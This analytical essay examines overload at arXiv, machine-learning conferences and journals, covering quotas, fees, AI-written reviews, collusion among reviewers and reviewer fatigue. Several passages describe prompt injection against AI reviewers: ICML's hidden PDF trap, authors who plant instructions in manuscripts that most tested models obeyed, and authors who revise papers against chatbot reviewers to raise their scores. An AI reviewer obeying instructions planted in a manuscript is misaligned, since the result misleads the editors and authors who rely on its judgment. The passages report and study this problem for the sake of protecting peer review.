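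The author only needs to know which papers are better. Authors seem to be decent at this, though they are bad at judging how good each paper is. Lawford cites a survey at a large computer science conference in which the median author put a paper's chance of acceptance at 70%, when the true rate was about 25%. At another conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. A lottery before review does not use these rankings.

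arXiv's quota differs from Lawford's in an important way, because it renews every month. Somebody who finishes five papers in September can submit two then, two in October and one in November. An author has to leave papers out permanently only by producing more than 24 a year. At three a month, twelve would be left over each year. For nearly everyone else, the rule sets the order in which papers appear and delays some of them. Lawford accepts that the gain may be smaller when authors decide one paper at a time.

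Because rejected papers count toward the limit, an author who submits a paper they are unsure about now risks losing half of that month's allowance. This gives even a moderately productive researcher some reason to finish the work properly or not submit it.

The limit could help moderators a lot without reducing submissions much. Suppose 500 people had each sent five papers in September. Limiting them to two each would have removed 1,500 papers, less than 4% of the total. If all 1,500 had needed a closer look, removing them would have cut the number of flagged papers in the earlier calculation by almost a fifth.

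### Would a fee work better?

The obvious alternative is to charge for each submission. Lawford compares the two methods at the same average load, with fees set so that authors submit as many papers overall as they would under the quota. If the fee affects all authors equally, the submitted papers are worth more on average. With ten manuscripts per author and an average of two submissions, authors submit every paper worth more than 0.8, and the average value is 0.90, compared with 0.86 under the quota. The fee does better because someone with four excellent papers can submit all four and someone with none can submit nothing, whereas under the quota each would submit two.

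However, the same fee deters some authors more than others. Suppose half the authors have generous budgets and submit any paper with a value above 0.65, while the other half submit only papers above 0.95. The load is unchanged, but the average value drops to 0.84 because the first group now submits mediocre work. In this example, the quota does better than the fee once the standard deviation of authors' cut-offs exceeds about 15% of the average cut-off. The fee does even worse if the authors it deters most have the best papers, and better if they have the weakest.

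When papers become easier to write, a quota can become preferable to a fee. The next example applies Lawford's formulas to invented numbers. Half of the authors are 25% more sensitive to fees than the rest, and the average load is always two papers per author.

| Manuscripts per author | Submitted by less fee-sensitive authors | Submitted by more fee-sensitive authors | Average value with the fee | Average value with the quota |
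|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

When everyone has twice as many manuscripts, the fee has to rise to keep the load down, and it completely shuts out the half of authors who are more sensitive to it, even though the two halves differ only modestly in means. Lawford notes that this total exclusion depends on a paper's value having a maximum. If a manuscript could be worth any amount, those authors would occasionally have one worth paying for.

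Long waits also discourage submissions. In Fourie's model, a rejected author can try the next journal down, so acceptance gains the author only the difference in value between the two. Suppose the better journal is worth 100, the next one 60, and the chance of acceptance is 20%. Trying the better journal first raises the expected value by 8. If waiting for the decision reduces the value of whatever follows by 5%, the gain falls to 4.6, and at 10% it falls to 1.2. A slow journal therefore needs only a small fee to deter authors. arXiv's purpose is speed, so it can't let its queue grow until authors lose interest and has to ration submissions in some other way.

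Evidence on the effects of fees is thin. Fourie found a median fee of $143 at the economics journals that charge one. Of the 66 journals he compared with a 2019 list, 23 had raised their fees and one had lowered its fee. This shows that journals find fees worth keeping, but not how many papers the fees deter or whether those papers are weak. Fees favor the authors who most want to try, who may or may not have the best work. Fourie also cites research showing that fees narrow the choices of accounting and finance researchers with less money. To soften this, 88 of the 500 journals in his census offer waivers to authors in low-income countries.

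Quotas are newer, so there is even less evidence about them. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal whose submissions had tripled in a year, introduced an annual quota in July 2026, and some conferences have also adopted limits. *The Accounting Review* allows eight new submissions per author in any two years. Lawford also reports that *California Management Review* found its existing caps insufficient and added a fee in September 2026.

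Using both a quota and a fee may be sensible, as Lawford suggests, because a quota limits how much each author can submit but not how many authors there are. A fee can also pay for more checking. If arXiv had charged $10 for each of September's submissions and deterred nobody, it would have collected about $400,000. But arXiv has always been free, and even a small fee would be hardest on people without a grant to pay it.

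### Who loses, and who gets round the rules

The quota will hurt some good researchers. Avasthi (2026) argues that arXiv has tied the amount of science entering the record to the time its volunteers can spare. Someone with automated lab equipment, or with AI agents running analyses overnight, may now get from a question to a result in days, and she sees no reason for such work to wait for a new month. This objection is serious and will become more so if honest researchers keep getting faster, because a fixed limit of two papers will restrain more of them.

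Authors can partly adapt by putting more into each paper. arXiv might welcome that, since it has complained about "salami papers", in which researchers split one study into several articles. A longer paper takes longer to check, though probably not as long as three separate ones.

Established groups can easily avoid the limit because it applies to the person who submits. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. A group of five could submit ten papers a month this way. arXiv could instead count every paper against all its authors, but Lawford warns that counting it in full against each co-author may discourage collaboration.

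This loophole may do little harm. A lone author with a chatbot has no colleagues to take turns submitting with, and anyone they recruited to submit would need an endorsement. The groups that can rotate submitters most easily are probably those whose papers need the least attention from moderators.

Research integrity experts welcomed the ban on unchecked AI output in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), but warned that arXiv might not be able to police it at scale. Sigurðsson says arXiv can build detection tools, but testing and installing them takes a lot of work, and they soon go out of date as AI systems improve and authors adapt.

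Patchy enforcement can still deter people who have something to lose. Suppose checking a paper's references takes two hours, and a year without arXiv would be as bad for a working researcher as losing 200 hours. A 1% chance of a ban is then enough to make checking worthwhile. The threat does almost nothing to deter people who only want one paper on arXiv. Some of them may also add people's names without asking, and Sigurðsson says arXiv has dealt with several papers whose submitters falsely claimed the backing of a whole collaboration.

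### Was arXiv close to a threshold?

arXiv's limits on authors don't show whether it faces a tipping threshold. An organisation that feared one would want to stay well below it, but one with an ordinary queue and unpaid volunteers would also have good reason to turn work away. The delays suggest that parts of arXiv were at or near saturation, but tipping would also require a strong enough feedback loop.

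Support tickets could create a feedback loop. If authors write in when their papers are late, staff who answer them have less time to clear the queue, so more papers are late. Suppose each delayed paper produces one ticket, and answering it takes a quarter as long as checking a held paper. Each delay then causes a quarter of another, so the effect fades after adding about a third to the original delay. The system would tip only if answering a ticket took at least as long as checking a paper. arXiv's figure of almost 9,000 tickets covers a single month, so it doesn't show whether tickets have been growing faster than submissions.

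Rejected papers could form another loop if authors kept resubmitting them, but the quota discourages that. A third possible loop comes from the peer review models, in which careless screening attracts more weak papers. The rise in rejection rates is mild evidence against this third loop, because it suggests that weak papers now have a harder time getting into arXiv. But rejections would also rise if the papers had got worse and moderators were no more careful than before.

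Strain at arXiv isn't new either. An older Scientific American article describes it as handling up to 1,200 submissions a day with money for only a handful of staff to help the moderators. In September 2026, it averaged about 1,350 a day. arXiv has kept running despite years of strain. It may be close to a threshold beyond which it would fail, but it may equally have adapted to being overstretched.

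Protecting volunteers' time seems the more likely explanation for the limit. Boboris and Dietterich justify it by the need for fairness and for time to improve arXiv's procedures, and neither describes delays causing further delays. Ginsparg did call language models "an existential threat to the entire enterprise", but he was worried that a quick look would no longer be enough to tell good papers from bad ones, which could make arXiv useless even if the queue were empty.

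Smaller preprint servers have responded similarly. SocArXiv, a social science server, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause was meant to relieve moderators and give them time to write a policy. At the engineering server engrXiv, moderators became stricter and declined roughly half of submissions, and engrXiv (2025) planned to recruit more moderators. The SocArXiv pause was close to the test for hysteresis because it reduced the load temporarily. But the server introduced new rules when it reopened, so a return to normal wouldn't show that the old system had recovered by itself.

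arXiv's limit has the same problem as an experiment, since arXiv is also changing its tools and has recently received new funding. Comparing fields would be more informative. The artificial intelligence category took on far more extra work than most others, and each category has its own moderators. If arXiv published waiting times and the number of held papers for each category, researchers could see whether delays rise and fall smoothly with the number of papers per moderator. A category that stayed slow for months after its load had dropped, with the same number of moderators and no old backlog left to clear, would be the first real sign of a threshold at arXiv.

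## Machine-learning conferences and AI-written reviews

arXiv depends on volunteer moderators and can't easily get more of them when submissions rise. Machine-learning conferences have a partial way round this problem, because they can require authors to review. A surge in papers then brings some of its own reviewers with it, and capacity can grow along with load.

### Making authors review

The biggest expansion was at AAAI, the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. AAAI (2026) received nearly 29,000 papers for its main track. After removing those that broke its rules, it had about 23,000 left to review, nearly twice as many as the year before. But the programme committee nearly tripled, to over 28,000 people, so the number of papers per member fell by about a third. Authors who were required to review did a large part of this work. In the first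 round, AAAI assigned each paper one of these "reciprocal" reviewers, two ordinary reviewers and a senior member to oversee them.

If each paper needs three reviews and brings one new reviewer, each reviewer has to write three, however many papers arrive. The load per reviewer rises when the same people use AI tools to write more papers, so conferences have begun to tie reviewing duties to the number of papers submitted. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, requires submitters to nominate a qualified reviewer for every paper, and anyone who submits four or more papers to serve in some role.

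ICLR's stricter rules for 2027 cap submissions at 20 per author and require anyone who submits three or more papers to review at least six, according to *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). If each paper gets three reviews, an author who submits 20 papers creates a need for 60 reviews but has to write only six, though co-authors may be required to write some of the rest. Only people with accepted papers at major venues count as qualified reviewers, so newcomers add to the reviewing load before they can help with it. In a simulation by Li and colleagues in which the number of researchers quadrupled, the share eligible to review fell from 74% to 55% before recovering to 68%.

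ICLR's reviewing has grown more slowly than its submissions. For the 2026 conference, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews of 19,525 valid submissions. For the 2027 conference, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, report 40,458 papers and 125,048 reviews by early November. The number of papers more than doubled while the number of reviews rose by about two-thirds, so the average fell from 3.9 reviews per paper to 3.1.

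### Two committees for the same papers

More reviewers are useful only if they judge papers about as well as the old ones did. The best test is to have two committees review the same papers independently, which NeurIPS has done twice. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). Both experiments used a random sample of about a tenth of submissions.

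| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Reviewers | 1,474 | over 8,000 |
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | about half |

Cortes and Lawrence report 25.0% disagreement in 2014, but the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, which is 25.9%. With either figure, measured disagreement did not rise even though the conference grew more than fivefold. The 2014 sample was small, so the results are compatible with a change ranging from a fall of ten percentage points to a rise of four.

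Authors' behaviour also complicates the comparison. In 2021, authors whose papers went to two committees knew they had two chances, and they withdrew less often after bad reviews. The committees accepted 22.7% of these papers, compared with 25.8% of the others. NeurIPS acknowledges that this may have skewed the results somewhat.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that peer review simply gets worse as a field grows. But they provide little evidence about overload, because the number of reviewers grew as fast as the number of papers, with about 1.1 submissions per reviewer in both years. Both experiments also took place before ChatGPT was released.

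### Five years of first impressions at ICLR

Nobody has repeated the two-committee experiment at a conference of 40,000 papers. Arbuzov and colleagues instead used the ratings that ICLR reviewers gave before authors replied. They estimated how much reviews of the same paper varied relative to differences in quality between papers, then simulated a conference that accepts the top 32%. "Quality" means whatever enough reviewers of a paper would agree on, which could still be wrong.

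| ICLR | Papers with ratings | Correlation between two reviews of a paper | Accepted list that a rerun would return | Chance of rejecting a top-tenth paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 56% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 54% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 54% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 52% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 47% | 25% |

The decline is real, but tired or careless reviewers don't seem to have caused the early part of it. Between 2023 and 2025, when the rating scale stayed the same, reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less than before. But the papers' ratings had moved closer together. Ratings of 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, and by 2025 six in ten ratings were one of the two marginal scores on either side of the acceptance line, so ordinary differences of opinion decided more cases. The new submissions may have been mostly middling,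 or reviewers may have become reluctant to give an 8, but we can't tell which from the ratings.

The share of the simulated conference's accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell by 5.4 percentage points in 2027 from the year before. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute 0.7 points of the drop to noisier ratings and 4.7 to how ICLR handled the load. It had about three reviews per paper instead of about four, and a four-level rating scale instead of a six-level one. With this setup, 21% of papers tied at the acceptance line, and the simulation chose among them at random.

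These figures also bear on the loop in which noisy reviews attract more submissions. Relative to the spread in quality, the typical error in a single review grew by about 24% while the number of papers grew more than eightfold. This gives an exponent of about 0.10 for the earlier measure of how steeply noise rises with load, or roughly 0.15 after allowing for the loss of a review per paper. The loop needed an exponent above 4 to sustain itself. Submissions are an imperfect measure of each reviewer's load, but the exponent was far below 4 even in 2027, when load clearly outgrew capacity.

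ICLR has also recovered from a similar episode. In 2020 it used a four-point scale with about three reviews per paper, and agreement between reviewers was the lowest in four years. Tang and colleagues treat 2020 as an outlier and blame the pandemic and a sudden expansion of the reviewer pool. The pandemic can't be the reason, since reviewers wrote those reviews in autumn 2019. ICLR later went back to a finer scale and more reviews per paper, and disagreement in the final scores showed no upward trend from 2018 to 2025, although submissions kept rising.

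Reviewers' final scores agree more than their first ones partly because reviewers talk to each other. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of a paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied, mostly because reviewers who had given low scores raised them. (These are raw ratings of papers that authors didn't withdraw, so the figures differ from those in the table.) The added agreement may not make the scores much more reliable. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, so discussion hardly increased agreement between the committees.

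In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) examined the text of up to 1,000 reviews per round from ICLR, NeurIPS and a system that serves language-technology conferences. They measured how much each review contained, whether authors could act on its comments, and whether it pointed to specific parts of the paper. They found no consistent decline in either the typical review or the worst tenth. A score combining these measures agreed moderately to strongly with human ratings of the same reviews.

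This is harder to interpret for the most recent years. A chatbot can easily produce a long, well-organised review full of requests and section numbers, whether or not its criticisms are correct. The measures were a reasonable guide to effort when a person had to write the whole review, but they can now mislead in the same way as a paper's polish.

### How many reviews does AI write?

The best-known estimate of AI-written reviews comes from Pangram, the company whose detector Wiki Education used. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram classed 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. If the 21% figure is right, AI wrote about 16,000 reviews.

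False alarms are unlikely to explain much of this. Pangram ran the detector on ICLR's reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it didn't label any fully human review as fully AI-generated. But the detector analyzes only the wording. Some of the people behind those 16,000 reviews may have read the paper, made notes and asked a chatbot to write them up, while others may have stopped checking and just pasted in the file and copied the answer.

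ICLR ran two detectors and told area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs then decided whether each flagged review was any good, so ICLR avoided punishing people on the detectors' results alone. This is fairer than an automatic penalty, but it gives more work to area chairs, who were already busy.

The evidence from ICML 2026 is firmer but concerns a narrower problem. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that some reviewers had agreed to use no AI. The organisers hid an instruction in every submitted PDF telling any language model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer would almost never use both by accident, and a person checked every match.

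ICML caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. It rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers. The 1% is consistent with Pangram's 21% because it covers only reviews by people who had promised not to use AI and who failed to notice or remove the phrases. The trap was public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period, so many others probably avoided it.

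Enforcement also used up capacity. ICML deleted the offending reviews, so area chairs had to find replacements. The conference warned that reviewers whose own papers had just been rejected might stop responding.

Invented references are another sign that some checks aren't happening. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports on citations that GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, found in papers NeurIPS had accepted. GPTZero also found more than 50 at ICLR 2026, but those papers were still under review, so the finding doesn't show that ICLR's reviewers would have missed them.

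ICLR later searched for fake references itself. Its software flagged many genuine ones, including some where the authors had translated a foreign title, so at least three people checked a flagged paper before ICLR rejected it. Confirming a fake reference took this much checking even though it is about the simplest error a paper can contain.

### When does AI reviewing save time?

AI can produce reviews quickly enough for any conference. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes how AAAI added one labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers, all generated in less than a day. Authors and committee members found these reviews useful and preferred them to human ones in some respects, such as technical accuracy. But every paper still had at least two human reviews. About one in seven committee members and chairs who answered a survey said the AI review had changed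 their evaluation, and more than half said it hadn't. An extra review may improve decisions, but it adds capacity only if people can then spend less time on each paper without lowering the standard.

Even then, the time saved may disappear if more papers arrive. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, give an exact condition for this. Reviewers can handle μ papers a month and M papers reach them, so the average delay is 1/(μ − M) months, as in the queue in the first section. The net capacity gain is

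Λ = (increase in μ) + (papers that AI newly filters out) − (additional papers that get past the filter)

The delay falls only if Λ is positive. For a small change, it falls by Λ times the square of the current delay.

Take an invented journal whose reviewers can handle 100 papers a month. It receives 50 genuine papers, 30 that are correct but unimportant, and 20 with technical flaws. Software already catches half of the flawed ones, so 90 papers reach reviewers and the average delay is three days. Better AI tools then save enough time for reviewers to handle 105 papers, and they catch two more flawed papers. The result depends on how many more unimportant papers the same technology brings in:

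| Additional unimportant papers a month | Λ | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +7 | 1.8 days |
| 4 | +3 | 2.3 days |
| 7 | 0 | 3 days |
| 12 | −5 | 6 days |
| 17 | −10 | grows without end |

Additional unimportant papers would do more harm than additional flawed ones because they contain no errors for the software to catch. The filter stops most flawed papers, and better filters may also deter people from submitting them. Bichler and Gopal cite evidence that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by about 42% after ChatGPT's release, and that much of the increase consisted of papers that editors rejected for contributing too little. If 42% more papers reached the invented journal's reviewers, they would have to spend 27% less time on each to keep the delay at three days.

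A conference has to announce decisions on a fixed date, so it can't let papers wait. In that case, Λ/μ gives the proportional change in the time reviewers can spend on each paper. With twelve more papers in the example, they would have to spend about 5% less time on each. ICLR made this kind of adjustment when it moved to three reviews per paper.

None of this is a tipping threshold, because the delay shrinks back if the extra papers stop coming. Bichler and Gopal do find a threshold elsewhere in their model, caused by lost trust. An acceptance is valuable only if readers believe that most accepted papers are good. If reviewers accept too many bad papers, good authors have less reason to submit, which lowers the share of good papers further.

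These invented numbers show how this can happen. Let γ be the share of accepted papers that are genuine, and suppose that good authors submit 100γ² papers. With 16 bad papers that reviewers can't tell from good ones, γ can settle at 0.8, but if a scandal pushes it below 0.2, it falls to zero. With 25 bad papers, γ can settle at about a half, and one more bad paper sends it to zero. Cutting the bad papers back to 16 doesn't help, because good authors are no longer submitting the papers that would restore the journal's reputation.

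The obvious sign of such a collapse would be strong researchers leaving. Nobody has reported that at ICLR, where submissions have doubled, but a rising total could hide the loss of the best authors. Tracking whether people with well-known earlier papers keep submitting would be more useful than counting submissions.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Three human reviewers bring different knowledge and prejudices, so some of their errors cancel out. Fewer errors may cancel among three AI reviews, because the reviews may come from the same model or from models with similar training. Averaging three reviews with independent errors removes 67% of the error variance. If the errors in any two reviews have a correlation of 0.6, averaging three removes 27%, and averaging a thousand removes only 40%.

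In Verma's own experiment, six OpenAI models made the same error of accepting too many papers. They reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 language-technology conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two accepted about two-thirds. All six models are now old, and Verma didn't tell them how many papers to accept. They may still have been able to tell good papers from bad, since a generous reviewer can rank papers correctly.

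Bichler and Gopal mention a more worrying result from a journal that AI agents founded. Referees working from the text alone flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they also flagged 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that these referees could barely tell flawed drafts from corrected ones.

AI reviewers are also easier to study than human ones, because an author can get a chatbot's review of a paper, revise the paper and repeat until the score goes up. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites controlled experiments in which changes to a paper shifted reviewers' judgments without improving its evidence, and others in which repeated feedback from an evaluator helped raise a paper's score. Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. ICML's trap suggests that this can work, since most of the models its organisers tested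 obeyed hidden instructions more than 80% of the time.

In Bichler and Gopal's terms, an author who can practise against the AI reviewer adds to the stream of unimportant papers that get past the filter. A conference can make this harder by keeping its review system private or changing it every year. It could also have the AI run a paper's code or check its proofs, since rewording alone can't change either.

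### Collusion and sabotage

Compulsory reviewing also creates a conflict of interest, because authors judge their competitors' papers. A reviewer can mark down a rival's paper or favor a friend's. Li and colleagues simulated both, using artificial researchers that try to get as many papers accepted as possible.

A larger conference is safer from collusion if it assigns papers at random. Suppose each paper has R reviewers from a pool of A people that includes the author, and m of the others are the author's allies. The chance that at least one ally reviews the paper is at most Rm/(A − 1). For a ring of 20 people in a pool of 10,000, with four reviewers per paper, this upper bound is 0.76%. One ally's high score often isn't enough, so the ring got only 0.24% of its papers accepted by cheating.

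But large conferences usually let reviewers bid for the papers they want, which removes the protection. If the conference grants 30% of allies' bids, a ring member's paper almost always gets at least one friendly reviewer, and cheating got 71% of the ring's papers accepted. The size of the pool then makes no difference. To keep the chance of a friendly reviewer below 10% for such a ring, the conference would have to grant fewer than 0.55% of allies' bids.

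Rules meant to reduce reviewers' workload can make sabotage more attractive. When every simulated researcher could submit the same number of papers, reviewers took 10% of their opportunities to sabotage rivals. When researchers with higher past scores could submit more, the rate rose to 61%, and the total value of accepted papers was 13.5% lower than with honest reviewing. ICLR's fixed cap of 20 submissions avoids this incentive, but its eligibility rule creates a weaker one, since rejecting newcomers keeps them out of the reviewer pool.

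Nobody knows how common either kind of cheating is. ICLR got a glimpse of it in 2025, while reviewers were discussing papers for its 2026 conference. Someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing software and released the names of many authors and reviewers, and reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment followed immediately. ICLR reset all scores to what they had been before the discussion, gave each paper a new area chair and extended the deadline for decisions. Reviewers' opinions then predicted acceptance much as they had in earlier years. The review process held up, largely because area chairs did a great deal of extra work.

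## Reviewers and moderators who refuse, tire or quit

ICLR's area chairs were willing to do the extra work, and much of the coping described so far depended on people like them. If a heavy load makes them refuse requests, make more mistakes or leave, capacity falls just when more is needed. That feedback could create a tipping threshold even where errors don't spread and noisy reviews attract few extra submissions.

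### More papers, more refusals

Large publishers report rapid growth in submissions. Achim cites rises of about 20% at Elsevier in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and more than 30% at Springer Nature, to 3.1 million. Elsevier's submissions grew by over 20% again in the first half of 2026, while the number of articles it published grew by 7%, according to *Half Year Results 2026* (2026), a transcript from its parent company, RELX. Erik Engstrom, RELX's chief executive, suggested that worries about research integrity may be sending more authors to established publishers. Some of the growth may therefore be papers that would once have gone to other publishers. A rejected paper is also counted again each time it is submitted to another journal.

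ScholarOne, a system that many journals use to manage submissions, received 3.86 million manuscripts in 2025, only 7% more than the year before. But Hansen (2026) reports in *The Pressure Point* that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were 33% higher than a year earlier, so the surge is no longer confined to the biggest publishers.

Editors are finding it harder to recruit reviewers. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) summarises eight years of ScholarOne data. Invitations to review have more than doubled since 2018, but the share accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024.

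The total number of acceptances was roughly constant or higher, so the falling acceptance rate doesn't show that reviewing capacity shrank. 43% of 100 invitations is 43 acceptances, and 22% of 200 is 44. The total would have fallen only if invitations had grown by less than about 95%. The dates don't match perfectly, since the growth in invitations may include 2025. If invitations had risen by only 80% by 2024, acceptances would have been down by 8%.

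Reviewing capacity can fall even when the number of acceptances stays constant. Editors stop inviting people once they have enough reviewers, so the number of acceptances depends on how many reviews the editors want as well as on how many people are willing to review.

The average reviewer seems to be accepting fewer invitations. Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne, says the reviewer pool grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025. If invitations doubled, the average person in the pool received about 30% more of them and accepted about a third fewer. If everyone had kept to a fixed number of reviews a year, the extra invitations would have lowered the acceptance rate from 43% to 33%, only about half of the actual fall.

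The other half could mean that experienced reviewers are worn out or that newcomers review only occasionally. Silverchair partly blames how editors choose whom to ask. The search methods editors use most have the lowest acceptance rates, while people who already have a relationship with the journal are the most likely to agree.

Refusals also lead to more invitations, because the editor has to ask somebody else, much as retries keep a computer server overloaded. Extra invitations would be self-defeating if they put people off so much that the total number of acceptances fell. A doubling of invitations that brings in hardly any more reviews is close to that point, and the figures for the average reviewer are worse still. But editors may not have needed many more reviews, and the pool of reviewers has changed a lot since 2018. Publishers could settle the matter by capping how many invitations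 some randomly chosen reviewers receive and counting the reviews they write.

Reviewers' output shows some signs of decline in the regions that journals have traditionally relied on. Silverchair's *Future of Peer Review Report 2025* (2025) shows that it fell by 5.7% in North America and 1.5% in Western Europe, but rose by 63% in East Asia, 80% in Southeast Asia and 93% in South Asia. A journal that keeps asking the same American professors could run short of reviewers while the worldwide supply grows.

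AI can't have started this trend. Reviewer refusals on ScholarOne began to rise in 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Achim cites an earlier study of six ecology and evolution journals, in which the share of invitations that led to a finished review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Editors have long complained about a shortage of reviewers, and journals have kept publishing.

For every 100 invitations, editors spend a combined 407 days waiting for people who decline or never answer. With 22% of invitees agreeing to review, that is about 18 days for each reviewer found. Yet over the seven years Silverchair studied, the average time from submission to acceptance fell by 6 to 19 days in the five fields it lists, with the biggest one-year improvement in 2024. The waits can overlap because editors can invite several people at once, and journals may have saved time at other stages. The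 averages also leave out rejected papers.

Journals have protected reviewers partly by sending them a smaller share of papers. In 2022, editors desk-rejected 1.69 manuscripts for each one they accepted, and Hansen puts the current figure at 2.49. For every thousand papers they accept, editors now have to assess and reject another 800 manuscripts without sending them to reviewers.

### How one journal absorbed a 42% rise

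*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews at the management journal *Organization Science* from January 2021 to February 2026. All four researchers are editors at the journal. Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023, and that earlier period already includes a year in which ChatGPT was available.

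They used Pangram's detector to estimate how much of each abstract AI had written. These are the outcomes for papers submitted after ChatGPT's release:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Gartenberg and colleagues write that papers above the 30% line had desk-rejection rates nearly 30 percentage points higher than those below it. But the rates they report are 62% and 43%, a gap of 19 points. Only the most heavily AI-written papers come close to a 30-point gap.

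Even that gap may have little to do with the AI text itself. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same authors, the amount of AI text no longer made a measurable difference to editors' decisions. People with weaker papers may be more likely to use a chatbot to write them. Teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries had a desk-rejection rate about 32 points higher than other teams after allowing for AI use, and using AI didn't narrow the difference.

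They attribute nearly all of the growth in submissions to AI, because papers with little AI text became less common while those with more multiplied. This isn't conclusive, since many people who would have submitted a paper anyway now use a chatbot to write it. A comparison of business schools gives better evidence. Gartenberg and colleagues identified 48 schools that had sharply increased their output in leading journals after a ranking began to count such papers, and matched them with 48 that hadn't. After ChatGPT's release, the first group's submissions grew by about 1.2 papers per school per year more than the second group's. Nearly all the additional papers had noticeable amounts of AI text. The combination of pressure to publish and easier writing seems to have increased submissions.

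Desk rejection kept much of the weakest work away from reviewers. The most heavily AI-written papers made up 10% of submissions after ChatGPT's release, but only 6% of those sent out for review. The burden fell on the deputy editors, who make the first decision. Some now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

The journal responded by recruiting, going from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60. The average load stayed about the same for deputy editors and reviewers, and fell in some cases for senior editors. Here a rising load led to more capacity, the opposite of the feedback that would cause tipping. It is less clear whether every journal could do the same, because journals recruit from overlapping groups of academics.

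Gartenberg and colleagues warn that "the humans are getting tired", but they don't measure tiredness or report how many editors have left. They do find that by early 2026, more than 30% of reviews showed some use of AI. Reviews with more AI text were harder to read than other reviews of the same paper, and discussed theory more and data less. These reviews had no detectable effect on whether the journal rejected a paper, perhaps because editors ignored them. An ignored review still counts as an accepted invitation, so the ScholarOne totals may overstate how much useful reviewing people do.

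Other journals have struggled more to keep up. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a letter from a journal that wouldn't consider a bioinformatics paper because submissions had risen dramatically and its reviewing capacity hadn't kept pace. Turner, who co-wrote the rejected paper, had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in six months while turning down more requests than ever, so a rise in refusals doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are doing less work.

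One letter is thin evidence, but it shows a journal with more submissions than it could handle. Turning papers away unread passes the work to other journals. It also gives people who write weak papers no particular reason to stop submitting, whereas from an ordinary desk rejection they at least learn that an editor wasn't impressed.

### How much does fatigue matter?

Reviewers who stay may get worse at the job as they review more items. In *The Indistinguishability Threshold*, a dissertation on AI-generated disinformation, Loth (2026) tested how well people recognise AI-written news. Their accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing, regardless of age or digital literacy. Loth also reports a "Fatigue Effect", in which people became worse at detection as the volume increased.

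If people are right only about half the time overall, they can't lose much accuracy as they tire, although they may start a little above chance and drift down to it. Spotting AI text is also harder than most checking, because a moderator who can look up a claim doesn't need to know who wrote it. Loth's results are a good reason not to rely on a quick look to spot AI text, even by someone who is fresh.

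Older laboratory work gives a better idea of how large the effect of fatigue might be. In Norman Mackworth's clock test from the 1940s, people watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported the rare times it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed roughly one in six of these double jumps during the first half-hour and about one in four after that, a rate that held fairly steady for the rest of the test.

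In Mackworth's task, tired people caught about 13% fewer jumps than fresh ones. If correctors in the error-stock model from the first section lost 13% of their maximum output, and each error still produced a copy every twenty days, the limit on new errors would drop from about 23 a day to 19. Fatigue of this size would use up much of a safety margin, but it wouldn't create a threshold where none existed.

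A tired checker still catches most of what a fresh one would. Each additional hour of work produces less than the one before, but the total keeps rising. A night's sleep also restores much of the lost performance, so fatigue alone is unlikely to keep a system in a bad state after the load has fallen. It could if a backlog kept people working long hours for months, though that is closer to burnout.

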